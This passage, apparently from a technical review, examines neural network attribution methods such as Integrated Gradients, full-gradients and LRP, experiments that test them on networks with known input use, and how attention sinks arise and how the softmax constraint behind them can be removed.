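provided that h / K is no larger than W. Sensitivity and specificity now sum to almost 2 instead of 1. The approach gets expensive when many features can change together. If the favorable values cover half the range in each of ten features, only about one random combination in 1,000 is favorable. It also needs a value for K, which is hard to establish for a large network. For a single, well-defined change to the input, though, it is hard to see why anyone would prefer to infer the answer from attribution scores.

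### Why biases need their own entries

Srinivas and Fleuret find a similar conflict, starting from the observation that D scores cannot summarize a linear model's D weights and one constant. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function, w·x + b, within each one. They ask for two properties, weak dependence and completeness. Weak dependence means that within a region, the scores may depend on w and b but not on the input's exact position. Their version of completeness is broader than the usual one because it requires only that some fixed formula, such as adding up the scores, recover the output f(x) from the scores and the input.

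No list with one score per input can have both properties in general. Under weak dependence, the D scores in a region depend only on the D + 1 numbers that define the model's linear function there, which are D weights and one bias. If the scores vary continuously with these numbers, two different linear functions must have the same scores. The recovery formula would then give both functions the same output at every point of the region, which is impossible because different linear functions cannot agree everywhere in an open region. Without continuity, one could pack two numbers into one, for example by alternating their digits, but nobody could read the result as an importance score.

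The extra number is the bias b, and the conflict disappears without it. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, so multiplying each input by its slope and adding up the results gives exactly f(x). The slopes are constant within a region, so both properties hold. Comparing with a baseline also removes the bias if the baseline lies in the same region as the input, because b cancels in the difference, but the baseline usually lies in another region with a different b.

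Integrated Gradients gives up weak dependence. In an example by Srinivas and Fleuret, the slopes for two inputs are 3 and 1 at both (1.5, 1.5) and (4, 4). Integrated Gradients scores them 2.5 and 3.5 at the nearer point but 10 and 6 at the further one, so their order reverses. The function in this example has jumps, which a ReLU network cannot have, but the reversal also occurs in a continuous function that a network can compute:

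f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 2x₂ + 2 × max(0, x₁ − 1)

| Input | Output | Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | Slopes | Bias entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 5.5 | 2.5 and 3 | 3 and 2 | −2 |
| (4, 4) | 18 | 10 and 8 | 3 and 2 | −2 |

Srinivas and Fleuret call such scores counterintuitive, because the output is more sensitive to x₁ at both points. That criticism seems a little too harsh. The Integrated Gradients scores correctly describe how the output changes along the path from (0, 0), where its slope with respect to x₁ is only 1 at the start. They are misleading only for someone who wants to know how a small change in the inputs at either point would affect the output.

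The last two columns are Srinivas and Fleuret's solution, which they call full-gradients. They treat every bias in the network as one more input and write the output as

f(x) = Σ xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σ bₖ × ∂f/∂bₖ

At (4, 4) this gives 12 + 8 − 2 = 18, and at (1.5, 1.5) it gives 4.5 + 3 − 2 = 5.5. The entries are the same at both points and still recover the output, so the longer list has both properties. In practice, the bias entries must also cover implicit biases, such as the running averages that some layers subtract. Srinivas and Fleuret found that implicit biases are often much larger than explicit ones.

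The drawback is that the list has an entry for every bias in the network, which makes it far too long to read. The theorem applies again to any attempt to reduce the list to one score per pixel. The paper's experiments illustrate this. Maps made from absolute values did best at identifying pixels that could be removed from photographs without much effect. But maps that kept the signs were much better at identifying which pixels to delete to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3.

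### Giving up one of the axioms

Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that completeness contradicts the obvious rule about local behavior, which is that a feature must score zero whenever small changes to it have no effect. Suppose a model outputs 1 for incomes of at least 30,000 and 0 otherwise, and the applicant earns 60,000. Earning 1,000 more or less makes no difference, so under the rule income must score zero. With a baseline of 20,000, however, completeness requires a score of 1.

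They conclude that the usual axioms are too restrictive and keep only linearity. Their method starts from the simplest possible models, which output 1 inside a box-shaped region and 0 outside. One decides what scores these should get, builds the real model as a sum of many such boxes, and adds up the scores. Different starting choices lead to different methods, several of them already familiar. In their introductory example, with two features between 0 and 1, the score of the first feature is the model's average output when that feature keeps its real value and the other one varies over its whole range:

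φ₁(x) = ∫₀¹ f(x₁, y) dy

This choice would work poorly for detecting ignored inputs. A model that always outputs 4 gives both features a score of 4, although neither has any effect. The framework allows but does not require subtracting the model's overall average, which would bring both scores to zero. A user who drops completeness therefore becomes responsible for a safeguard that completeness had provided.

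Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose giving up linearity instead, in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*. They point out that many different changes to a model leave its Shapley values untouched. With ten features there are 1,023 nonempty sets of features, each with its own output, and the Shapley calculation reduces these to ten scores. That leaves 1,013 independent ways to change the outputs without changing any score. Li and colleagues designed nonlinear methods that keep the other axioms, and their experiments suggest that these can be better at finding the features that matter most. These methods would not help with the lending models, though, because all three models give 0 with both the baseline income and the real one. Any method that uses only these two outputs, linear or not, must score them the same.

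Haddad, Barkan and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Local Completeness*, keep the idea of completeness but apply it to many parts of the input at once. They start from the observation that completeness alone is trivial to achieve. Take any scores at all and multiply each of them by

[f(x) − f(x′)] / Σ aⱼ

and they will sum to the right total, as long as they did not sum to zero before. Even a map that gives every pixel the same score passes after this adjustment. (Unlike normalization to one, the adjustment preserves the total effect.)

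The method therefore blacks out random parts of an image and runs the model on the rest. The scores of the visible pixels should sum to the model's output on the masked image minus its output on a black one. In the paper's illustration, a picture of an owl has a value of 0.8, and so do three versions that each hide a different part of the background. If no score is negative, the hidden parts must all score zero, and the full 0.8 belongs to the strip with the owl. Real images rarely allow an exact solution, so the method adjusts the scores over about 500 steps to minimize the remaining discrepancies, called completeness gaps. When any single word is enough to produce the full effect, as in model C, no set of scores can satisfy every masked version, so a persistent gap would be a useful warning.

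The method performed well on image classifiers, the only models in the study. Haddad and colleagues measured how quickly a model's confidence rises as the most important pixels appear and falls as they disappear. On 10,000 photographs and the network DenseNet201, the method scored 51.4, compared with 46.7 for the best competitor and 32.9 for Integrated Gradients. The method itself uses similar masking, which probably gives it an advantage on this test. Its lead was smaller on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds for which researchers can measure the importance of each body part. There it led by 0.78 to 0.73 with one network and 0.88 to 0.87 with another.

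### Conserved totals in transformers

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a related weakness in layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, splits relevance equally between the two factors of a multiplication. It therefore gives the three inputs scores of 6, 6 and 12 if the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes 2 × (3 × 4). Both networks compute the same function, and both sets of scores add up to the output, 24. Setting any one input to zero would lower the output by 24, so the inputs are equally important by the leave-one-out measure, a form of occlusion.

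You et al. trained two small attention networks on images of digits to see whether this happens outside arithmetic. The networks shared their weights and differed only in the order of two matrix multiplications. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79. A method that depends only on the function would give a correlation of 1, as Integrated Gradients did.

These small networks had no softmax in their attention, and You and colleagues suspected that softmax causes a second problem. When a head has no reason to prefer any token, softmax still gives every token the same positive weight. AttnLRP passes relevance back through these weights, as if this default had been a response to the text. CP-LRP avoids the issue by treating attention weights as fixed. You and colleagues compared both with leave-one-out scores on BERT, a language model from 2018, after fine-tuning it on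 two sets of movie reviews:

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation, IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Attention rollout (attention weights multiplied across layers) | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |

On SST, skipping the softmax step more than doubled the correlation, and most of the gain came from the middle and later layers. On the longer IMDB reviews, it made almost no difference. Integrated Gradients is complete and linear, yet here it fails to predict the effect of a simple intervention on a trained model. This is consistent with the concern behind Bilodeau's theorem, though removing a word is a bigger change than the theorem addresses.

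These correlations are not a verdict on the methods, because leave-one-out scores are an imperfect reference that shares occlusion's blind spot for repeated words. You and colleagues also compared the effect of deleting the most relevant words first with that of deleting the least relevant first. On IMDB, the leave-one-out ranking scored 3.14, while AttnLRP scored 6.36 and CP-LRP 6.75. Normalization may also have affected the correlations, because they rescaled every map to sum to one before computing them. Dividing a map by a positive total does not change its correlation, but dividing by a negative total reverses the sign, and averaging over such reversals could push a result toward zero.

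### What a raw total still establishes

Apart from that last complication, none of these results involves normalization. Bilodeau's theorem and Srinivas and Fleuret's proof are about complete scores, and the multiplication example is about how LRP divides a conserved total. The limits also apply to shares, because two models with the same scores have the same shares. But models with the same shares can have different scores. Models A and B have identical shares and very different totals, and no theorem here implies that their raw totals are misleading. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) addresses a different problem. It gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once, because equally good models can rank them differently.

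Completeness also remains useful for checking the sum of the scores, as Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that when a program approximates Integrated Gradients with a sum of steps, the gap between the scores' sum and their required total is exactly the numerical error of the approximation.

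If the total f(x) − f(x′) is nonzero, the model's outputs on the real input and the baseline differ, so the model cannot have ignored the difference between those inputs. A total of zero does not show whether the model ignored it, because the rising and constant lending models both have a total of zero. Computing the total takes two runs of the model and no attribution method.

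## Experiments on networks whose use of the input is known

The theorems describe what can happen for some model in a broad class. To test attribution methods on an actual network, researchers must know beforehand which parts of the input it uses. Several experiments, mostly with images, are set up so that this is known, and most rescale the scores before comparing them.

### A constant that the network cancels

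Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, started with a network that recognizes handwritten digits from pixels between 0 (black) and 1 (white). They then made a second network that receives the same pictures with 1 subtracted from every pixel. To cancel this shift m, they changed only the biases of the first layer:

b₂ = b₁ − w·m

In the first network, a neuron with one input, a weight of 2 and a bias of 0 has a value of 1.5 when the pixel is 0.75. In the second network, the same pixel is −0.25 and the bias is 2, so the value is again 1.5. The later layers are identical, so the two networks give the same output for every picture.

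Plain gradients passed the test because they depend on the weights, which had not changed. Gradient × input and LRP failed. In the one-neuron example, gradient × input gives 1.5 in the first network and −0.5 in the second. Integrated Gradients failed with an all-zero baseline but passed when the baseline was a black image, which is 0 for the first network and −1 for the second.

Kindermans and colleagues then replaced the uniform shift with a pattern based on a drawing of a cat and again adjusted the biases to cancel it. The maps from gradient × input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with either baseline showed a cat, although the cat had no effect on any output. Only PatternAttribution, which derives its reference point from how the data vary, was unaffected.

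For Integrated Gradients, the failure comes from the baseline. An all-zero picture is black for the first network and white for the second, so the two sets of scores measure changes from different starting points. Adding the cat to the baseline as well would make the two networks' scores identical, because the biases would cancel it at every step of the path. But someone using another person's preprocessing may not know that the baseline needs this change. LRP's basic rule has no baseline, so it can't be corrected this way.

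Kindermans and colleagues compared the maps by eye. Their only statement about rescaling is that they drew the maps as in the Integrated Gradients paper. Rescaling could have hidden a difference that was only in the size of the scores, but it could not have removed the image of a cat from a map.

### Scrambled weights and scrambled labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, destroyed what a network had learned and checked whether its saliency maps changed. In one test, they replaced the weights with random numbers, layer by layer, from the output to the input. In the other, they trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorized more than 95% of their training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones.

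Plain gradients and GradCAM, which builds a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, passed. The maps from Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients during backpropagation, and from its combination with GradCAM barely changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had become random, and the rank correlation with the original map stayed high for absolute scores but fell to zero almost at once for signed scores.

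Adebayo and colleagues rescaled the maps to lie between −1 and 1. They acknowledged in a footnote that this hides the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores, but argued that it would not affect how people perceive the maps. That is probably true, which is why a rescaled map is a poor way to detect an ignored input.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied to an earlier version of the study in *A Note About*. They blamed the way the scores had been processed. About 80% of the pixels in a digit picture are black. With a black baseline, these pixels score exactly zero in any network, and a rank correlation counts the shared zeros as agreement. Even if the other 20% of the absolute scores were unrelated, the correlation would be about 0.98. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4. Random scores also reach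 about 0.4 when multiplied by the same picture, as Integrated Gradients in effect does with its scores.

Sundararajan and Taly also printed the sum of the raw attributions under each map. The sum approached zero as more layers became random, because the network's score for the original label fell. The maps stayed vivid because they had stretched each one to the full range of brightness, which is the problem of models A and B in an actual network. The sum won't always reveal random weights, though. The random weights here were very small (a standard deviation of 0.01), which pushes outputs toward zero, and larger ones could have produced a large total.

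The choice of pictures also affects the result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) trained networks on pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop now passed, and its maps highlighted the object that determined the label. A method's failure is hard to see on pictures with a single object, because any network's map will tend to follow that object's edges.

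The choice of similarity measure also affects the result. For a vision transformer, *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared the model's built-in explanation maps before and after randomizing all the weights. The maps' cosine similarity was still 0.963, but the overlap between their top 10% of patches fell to 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth maps without negative scores almost always have a high cosine similarity. For example, the maps (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1) rank two patches in opposite order, yet their cosine similarity is 0.98. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits structural similarity, another common measure, because it can stay misleadingly high after randomization. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still cites both the constant-shift and the randomization experiments as reasons to doubt attribution methods. That doubt seems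 fair for the methods that failed outright, but less fair for Integrated Gradients, because much of its apparent failure came from the choice of baseline and from discarding the scores' signs and totals.

### Networks with weights set by hand

Training cannot guarantee that a network uses the features its designers had in mind. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) demonstrate this with a network trained on two pictures, each with one object in the center and another near the edge. The network classified both pictures correctly. When shown only the edge objects, it was still right every time, but when shown only the central objects, it was right half the time, which is chance. It had ignored the central object, so a researcher who assumed that both objects mattered would have marked an accurate attribution map as wrong.

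They therefore set the weights themselves. Their main network counts the pixels of each foreground color in a picture and names the most common one. To recognize a color, it computes

C(r, g, b) = ReLU(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2)

where each I is 1 if that channel has exactly the right value and 0 otherwise. C is therefore 1 only when all three channels match, and later layers add up the ones. Every foreground pixel matters equally and the background doesn't matter at all.

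With aⱼ for the score of pixel j, and gⱼ equal to 1 for relevant pixels and 0 for the rest, the two measures are

precision = Σ |aⱼgⱼ| / Σ |aⱼ|  and  recall = Σ |aⱼgⱼ| / Σ |gⱼ|

Precision is the share of the total absolute score that falls on relevant pixels, so it does not depend on the scale of the scores. Recall divides the absolute score on those pixels by their number, so without rescaling it would depend on the scale and could exceed 1. Zhang, Li and colleagues therefore first rescale every map to lie between −1 and 1. Suppose two relevant pixels score 0.8 and 0.2 and two background pixels score 0.2 and 0.05. Precision is 1.0 / 1.25, or 80%. After division by the largest score, recall is (1 + 0.25) / 2, or 62.5%. Scores a thousand times smaller would give the same two results, so the test checks where the scores fall but not whether they have the right size.

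A method passes if the harmonic mean of precision and recall is at least 0.5:

| Method | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP (Shapley values estimated with DeepLIFT) | with signs ignored | with positive or negative scores tested separately |
| LIME (scores whole segments of a picture) | with segments from the SAM model | with segments from the older Felzenszwalb algorithm |
| Integrated Gradients and occlusion | with the true background color as baseline | with a black baseline |
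| GradCAM | for positive contributions | not tested on negative ones, which it cannot show |

The true background was nearly black, with a value of 20 out of 255 in each channel, and Integrated Gradients passed with this color as the baseline but failed with pure black. Part of the pass is automatic, because background pixels that match the baseline do not change along the path and score zero whatever the network computes. Precision over all relevant pixels would therefore be perfect even with random weights. On a photograph, nobody knows which baseline would have this effect.

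Zhang, Li and colleagues point out that a method's failure on one network refutes the claim that it works on every network of that kind, while a pass does not show that the method works in general. A failure on the color counter also does not show how many trained networks would cause the same failure. All their networks use every relevant pixel, and none is a transformer.

### Logical functions with irrelevant inputs

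In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) trained networks on tasks whose logic they knew completely. Most inputs feed AND, OR or XOR gates (XOR is true when exactly one of its inputs is true). A few reference inputs feed no gate, so the correct label never depends on them. The networks were small convolutional networks and two-layer transformers, and the main results use only those that classified every test example correctly.

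Schwenke and Atzmueller require every input needed for the label to score higher than all the reference inputs. None of the 14 methods managed this consistently. The table gives the percentage of examples, with both classes weighted equally, in which at least one needed input fell short:

| Method | Examples with an error |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 26% |
| DeepLIFT | 32% |
| KernelSHAP | 45% |
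| LRP | 46% |
| Attention weights | 48% |
| GradCAM++ | 50% |

These results depend only on the order of the scores, so dividing by a positive total would not change them, but the treatment of negative scores does affect them. For each method, Schwenke and Atzmueller tried keeping negative scores, setting them to zero and taking their absolute values, then used whichever option gave the fewest errors, so these rates are favorable to the methods.

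A trained network's logit can change slightly with a reference input even when the label doesn't, as Schwenke and Atzmueller acknowledge. A small score for such an input may therefore be correct, but so slight an effect hardly justifies ranking the input above one that determines the label.

In a further test, they masked every input that scored no higher than the top reference input and trained new networks on the rest. Even after accounting for informed guessing, the new networks' accuracy was on average 4 to 21 percentage points higher than the remaining values should have allowed, depending on the method. The networks must have learned something from the pattern of masked inputs. The scores therefore contained information about the label, but not simply as high scores for relevant inputs.

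### A password in a long prompt

The closest counterpart for language models is an experiment by Zhang, Wang and colleagues in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS 2025). They hide a sentence containing an invented password, "Yin", in long, unrelated text and ask the model for the password at the end. After checking that the answer is right, they attribute the answer token "Yin" to the prompt. Their hit ratio is the share of the total score that falls on the system prompt, the password sentence and the question. To compare methods with different units, they rescale each prompt's scores to sum to one.

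The table below gives the hit ratios for the model Mistral-7B. The last two columns, calculated from those ratios, give the average score of a relevant token divided by the average score of a token in the unrelated text.

| Method | Hit ratio, 1,000 tokens | Hit ratio, 10,000 tokens | Relevant ÷ unrelated, 1,000 | Relevant ÷ unrelated, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | 7.2% | 0.7% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
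| Gradient × input | 13.6% | 1.8% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| TokenSHAP (sampled Shapley values) | 15.5% | 3.7% | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| AT2 (a linear model of attention weights) | 20.4% | 5.6% | 3.3 | 8.2 |
| ABO | 45.3% | 15.4% | 10.7 | 25.2 |

ABO is Zhang, Wang and colleagues' own method. It adds an adjustable number to the attention each token receives, searches for the values that make "Yin" most probable, and penalizes raising the attention to many tokens at once.

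They conclude that attribution gets worse as prompts get longer, with over 90% of the score going to irrelevant tokens at 10,000 tokens. For anyone reading shares, this is a serious problem. But the last two columns show that these methods separated a typical relevant token from a typical irrelevant one better in the longer prompt. The hit ratio falls because the irrelevant text has far more tokens and the total has to stay at one. (Not every method improved. On Llama 2, the ratio for gradient × input fell from 1.7 at 1,000 tokens to 0.9 at 4,000.)

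Estimation error alone could produce such a decline. Suppose the 72 or so relevant tokens have a total score of 4.0 logits, and every other token has a true score of zero but an average absolute error of 0.008. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens the errors add up to 7.4, and the hit ratio is 35%. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens they add up to 79.4, and the hit ratio is 4.8%, even though each score is as accurate as before. Publishing the totals before rescaling would show how much of the decline comes from estimation error.

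The benchmark also assumes that the unrelated text has no effect. A correct answer shows that the text did not change which token ranked first, but the text may still have lowered the probability of "Yin". If it did, a nonzero score for the text would be right. Comparing the probability of "Yin" with and without the text would show whether this happened.

### A language model made to ignore its document

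In the password test, the model uses the important part of the prompt. The attribution literature seems to have no test of the opposite case, a language model trained or edited to ignore part of its prompt, but it does have similar tests. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol by Bastings and colleagues that plants shortcut words in a text classifier's training data, verifies that the classifier relies on them, and checks whether attribution ranks them near the top. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used pairs of sentences that differ by a known change in sentiment, and scored internal features of GPT-2 small rather than tokens. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, attribution scored 0.79 at locating added sentiment but only 0.52 at locating removed sentiment. If that pattern holds for tokens, attribution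 will be weakest at showing that something has no influence.

Existing work provides the methods needed for the missing experiment. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 to answer either from a given text or from prior knowledge, as instructed, with 85–95% accuracy. It also found a single direction in one layer that controls which of the two the model does, so an experiment could change the behavior without changing the prompt. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) offers a way to label the result. It withholds one piece of information at a time, samples new answers, and counts a piece as having no influence if it only supports what the model would have answered anyway.

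An experiment could combine them as follows:

1. Ask for the capital of France and supply a paragraph that correctly names Paris. Set the knob to "text" in one run and to "prior knowledge" in the other, and keep only questions for which the logit of the answer is nearly equal in both.
2. Replace the paragraph with one that names a different city. The answer should change in the "text" setting, and the logit should hardly move in the other.
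3. Compute attribution scores for the original paragraph in both settings, using the same baselines, and save them before and after normalization.
4. Test whether someone who sees only the shares can tell the two settings apart, and whether the raw scores make this easier.

Testing intermediate positions of the knob would show whether the raw total shrinks in step with the paragraph's influence. Even a clear failure would not show how often ordinary models ignore a document, because the knob makes the network ignore it on purpose. Estimating that requires withheld-input tests on prompts from actual use.

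Compiled transformers are a better way to be certain which inputs a network uses than blocking all attention from later tokens to the paragraph. Blocking would guarantee that the model ignores the paragraph, but it would also make the paragraph's gradients and attention weights zero automatically, so the test would be too easy. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes Tracr, which translates short programs into transformers, so researchers know exactly which inputs the network uses. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) mentions a set of 86 programs whose transformers are supposed to be more realistic than Tracr's. Such networks have no knowledge of capitals to fall back on, but a program could include a fixed default answer instead.

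## Attention weights, which must sum to one

The model computes attention weights so that they sum to one, so a user cannot avoid the problem by skipping the rescaling. In the earlier example, "The capital of France is", the weight on "The" is 0.50, even though that word carries no information about France. Weights like this are common in trained language models and usually mean that the head is adding very little.

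### How a head adds almost nothing

Attention scores measure how well each key matches the query. Like next-token probabilities, attention weights depend only on the differences between scores. If two tokens score 2 and 0, their weights are 0.881 and 0.119. If they score −8 and −10, neither matches the query, but the weights are the same. Because the weights must sum to one, a head cannot lower all of them when no token is relevant. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes this constraint as a widely discussed explanation for attention sinks, the tokens that receive much attention weight regardless of their content.

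The head's output is a mix of value vectors, so it can still be close to zero if the values cancel or if most of the weight falls on a token whose value vector is close to zero. In trained models, the weight often falls on such a token, usually the first one. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as having a sink if the first token's average weight exceeded 0.3. In LLaMA3-8B, 99% of heads met this criterion on ordinary text and 91% on random tokens. The first token's value vectors were also much smaller than those of other tokens.

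Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.9 on a sink and 0.1 on "France". The norm of a vector is its length.

| Token | Weight | Norm of the value vector | Weight × norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| "France" | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |

The sink has 90% of the weight but less than 2% of the combined contribution. Its real effect is on the size of the output. If all the weight had gone to "France", the output would have had a norm of 5, and the sink reduces this to about 0.5. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, write this as a product. If the sink's value is zero and its weight is w, then

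output = (1 − w) × Σ [ wⱼ / (1 − w) ] vⱼ

where the sum runs over the other tokens. The expression in square brackets is what remains if someone leaves the sink out of an attention map and rescales the rest to sum to one, and this step loses the factor 1 − w. In the example, "France" would get 100% whether the sink's weight was 0.9 or 0.999, although the output would be a hundred times smaller in the second case.

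Under one condition, a small output even forces a large weight onto the sink. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, assume that the values are well separated, which means that every other token's value extends at least c₁ in some common direction, while the sink's norm is at most c₀. In that direction, the other tokens contribute at least (1 − w)c₁ and the sink can cancel at most wc₀. If the output's norm is at most δ, it follows that

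w ≥ (c₁ − δ) / (c₀ + c₁)

With c₀ = 0.01, c₁ = 5 and δ = 0.509, the sink's weight must be at least 0.896, close to the 0.9 in the table. The condition matters because values that point in opposite directions could cancel without any sink.

### A task that softmax attention cannot solve without a sink

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) describes a task that a model cannot solve by cancellation. Each sequence begins with a start token that has no content. One later token is marked as the trigger, and the others are ordinary tokens with random content. The model must output the average of the tokens after the start token, up to and including the trigger, when it reaches the trigger, and zero at every other position.

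The theorem for a single attention layer states that as a model's worst-case error approaches zero, its weight on the start token approaches 1 at every position except the trigger, for all but an arbitrarily small fraction of sequences. The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose a very accurate model leaves a fixed amount of weight off the start token at some non-trigger position. Some ordinary token must then receive a substantial weight.
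2. The output there has to be almost zero, so that token's value vector must be almost zero too. Cancellation by other tokens does not help, because the model must also be right on shorter sequences, where those tokens are absent and the remaining weights are at least as large.
3. This applies to a whole range of token contents. Two tokens with clearly different content must therefore both have values near zero.
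4. Place each of the two in a sequence of its own, between the start token and the trigger. The correct averages differ by half the difference between the tokens. But neither token contributes anything noticeable to the output, and the trigger's own contribution cannot make up the difference, so the model must be wrong on at least one sequence.

ReLU attention applies ReLU instead of softmax to the scores and divides by the number of positions rather than by the sum. All the weights can be zero at once, so the head can output zero without a sink. It solves the task exactly with a weight of zero on the start token. Ran-Milo notes that the proof also covers other kinds of attention, even if their weights don't sum to one, as long as the total weight cannot fall below some fixed positive amount and adding a token never raises the weight of an existing one.

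Models trained on sequences of 16 tokens behaved as predicted. A single softmax head put nearly all its weight on the start token at every non-trigger position, with almost no variation over 1,000 test sequences. A ReLU head reached similar accuracy with almost no weight on the start token. In a softmax model with four layers of four heads, one head in the last layer had no sink, but other heads had one. This fits the weaker theorem for deeper models, which guarantees a sink only in at least one layer and at least one position.

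The paper's title is broader than its result, which covers one family of artificial tasks and models built only from attention layers. Still, the task resembles what some heads in real language models do. Ran-Milo cites a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token, and one in Llama 2 7B that is active on code but attends to the first token when processing Wikipedia text.

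### Training models without the constraint

If the fixed total causes sinks in language models too, removing it should make them disappear. Researchers have tried this in three ways.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, added 1 to the denominator of softmax:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (1 + Σ exp(sⱼ))

The 1 added to the softmax denominator acts like an extra token with a score of 0 and no value vector. Scores of 2 and 0 now give weights of 0.787 and 0.107. Scores of −8 and −10 give weights that add up to only 0.0004, so a reader can now see from the weights alone that the head is practically off.

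Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with the sigmoid function, which turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 that doesn't depend on the other tokens' scores. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) kept softmax but multiplied each head's output by a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token.

| Change | What the figures measure | Before | After |
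|---|---|---|---|
| Null term in softmax | First token's share of all attention | 46% | 4% |
| Sigmoid, 60 million parameters | Heads with a sink on the first token | 18.2% | 0.4% |
| Sigmoid, 1 billion parameters | Heads with a sink on the first token | 45.1% | 2.5% |
| Gate, average over layers | First token's share of attention | 46.7% | 4.8% |
| Gate, layer 21 | First token's share of attention | 83% | 4% |

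A null term lowers every token's weight, so part of the drop in the first row could be automatic. But the first token also stopped standing out from the others. It had the highest weight in 53% of all combinations of a query and a head before the change and in 2% after it. (The abstract gives a drop from 65% to 3.3%, but those figures count how often the first token ranks highest in a larger model, and that comparison also changed the training optimizer.)

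For sigmoid attention, Gu and colleagues divided the weights by their total before looking for sinks, so smaller totals don't explain the drop in sinks. They also trained a sigmoid model with this division built in, and sinks appeared in 30% of its heads, more than with ordinary softmax. This control is the best evidence that the division is responsible for sinks, because nothing else about the sigmoid changed.

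Another of their experiments tested the role of the value vector. They gave each head an extra key whose value they fixed at zero, and the sinks moved there from the first token. When they raised the norm of the fixed value to 20, only 1.5% of heads still had a sink on the extra key, and 26% had one on the first token again. Heads put the weight on the extra key only as long as its value had little effect on the output.

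The gate variants that Qiu and colleagues tested support the same conclusion. The first token received 30% of the attention when all heads shared the same gate values, 36% when the gate did not depend on the input, and 45% when the gate could not go below one half. Attention sinks almost disappeared only when the gate could shut down individual heads for individual tokens.

None of these changes made the models noticeably worse, and developers have adopted two of them. According to Fu and colleagues, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V4 use a null term with a learned size, and Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 use gates, while Llama 3 and Qwen3 have ordinary softmax attention. Attention maps from these models are therefore not directly comparable.

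With a null term, the raw weights reveal how active a head is, but only until someone rescales them. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that the new weights equal the ordinary softmax weights multiplied by one number for the whole head:

g = σ(log Σ exp(sⱼ) − b)

Here σ is the sigmoid function and b is the score of the null term, which is 0 in Kaul and colleagues' version. When the scores are 2 and 0, g is 0.893, and when they are −8 and −10, g is 0.0004. Dividing the weights by their total cancels g and restores 0.881 and 0.119 in both cases.

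Gated models are harder to interpret in one respect, because their softmax weights still sum to one and the gate acts only afterwards. The average gate value in Qiu and colleagues' best variant was 0.116, so the gate blocks most of what the heads compute. In an ordinary model, a large weight on the first token at least suggests that a head is idle, but in a gated model, an idle head can put most of its weight on "France". Its attention map then looks sensible, and someone who doesn't also check the gate won't notice that the head is idle.

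### Sinks that do contribute

A head that puts a large weight on a sink is not always idle. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sinks that do nothing from sinks that broadcast, meaning they add the same vector to many tokens at once. If the sink in the worked example had a value norm of 5 instead of 0.01, it would contribute 4.5 and "France" would contribute 0.5. The sink would then dominate the output, even though the attention map would be identical.

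Fesser and colleagues first produced each kind of sink separately in small models. A head that had to output zero for some tokens and copy the others developed a sink with a value near zero. A model that had to add information from one token to all the others developed a sink with a value as large as any other token's. They then found both kinds in DINOv2-G, a large vision transformer. The idle sinks, mostly in early and middle layers, had less than a fifth of the usual value norm. The broadcast sinks were in deeper layers and had typical value norms.

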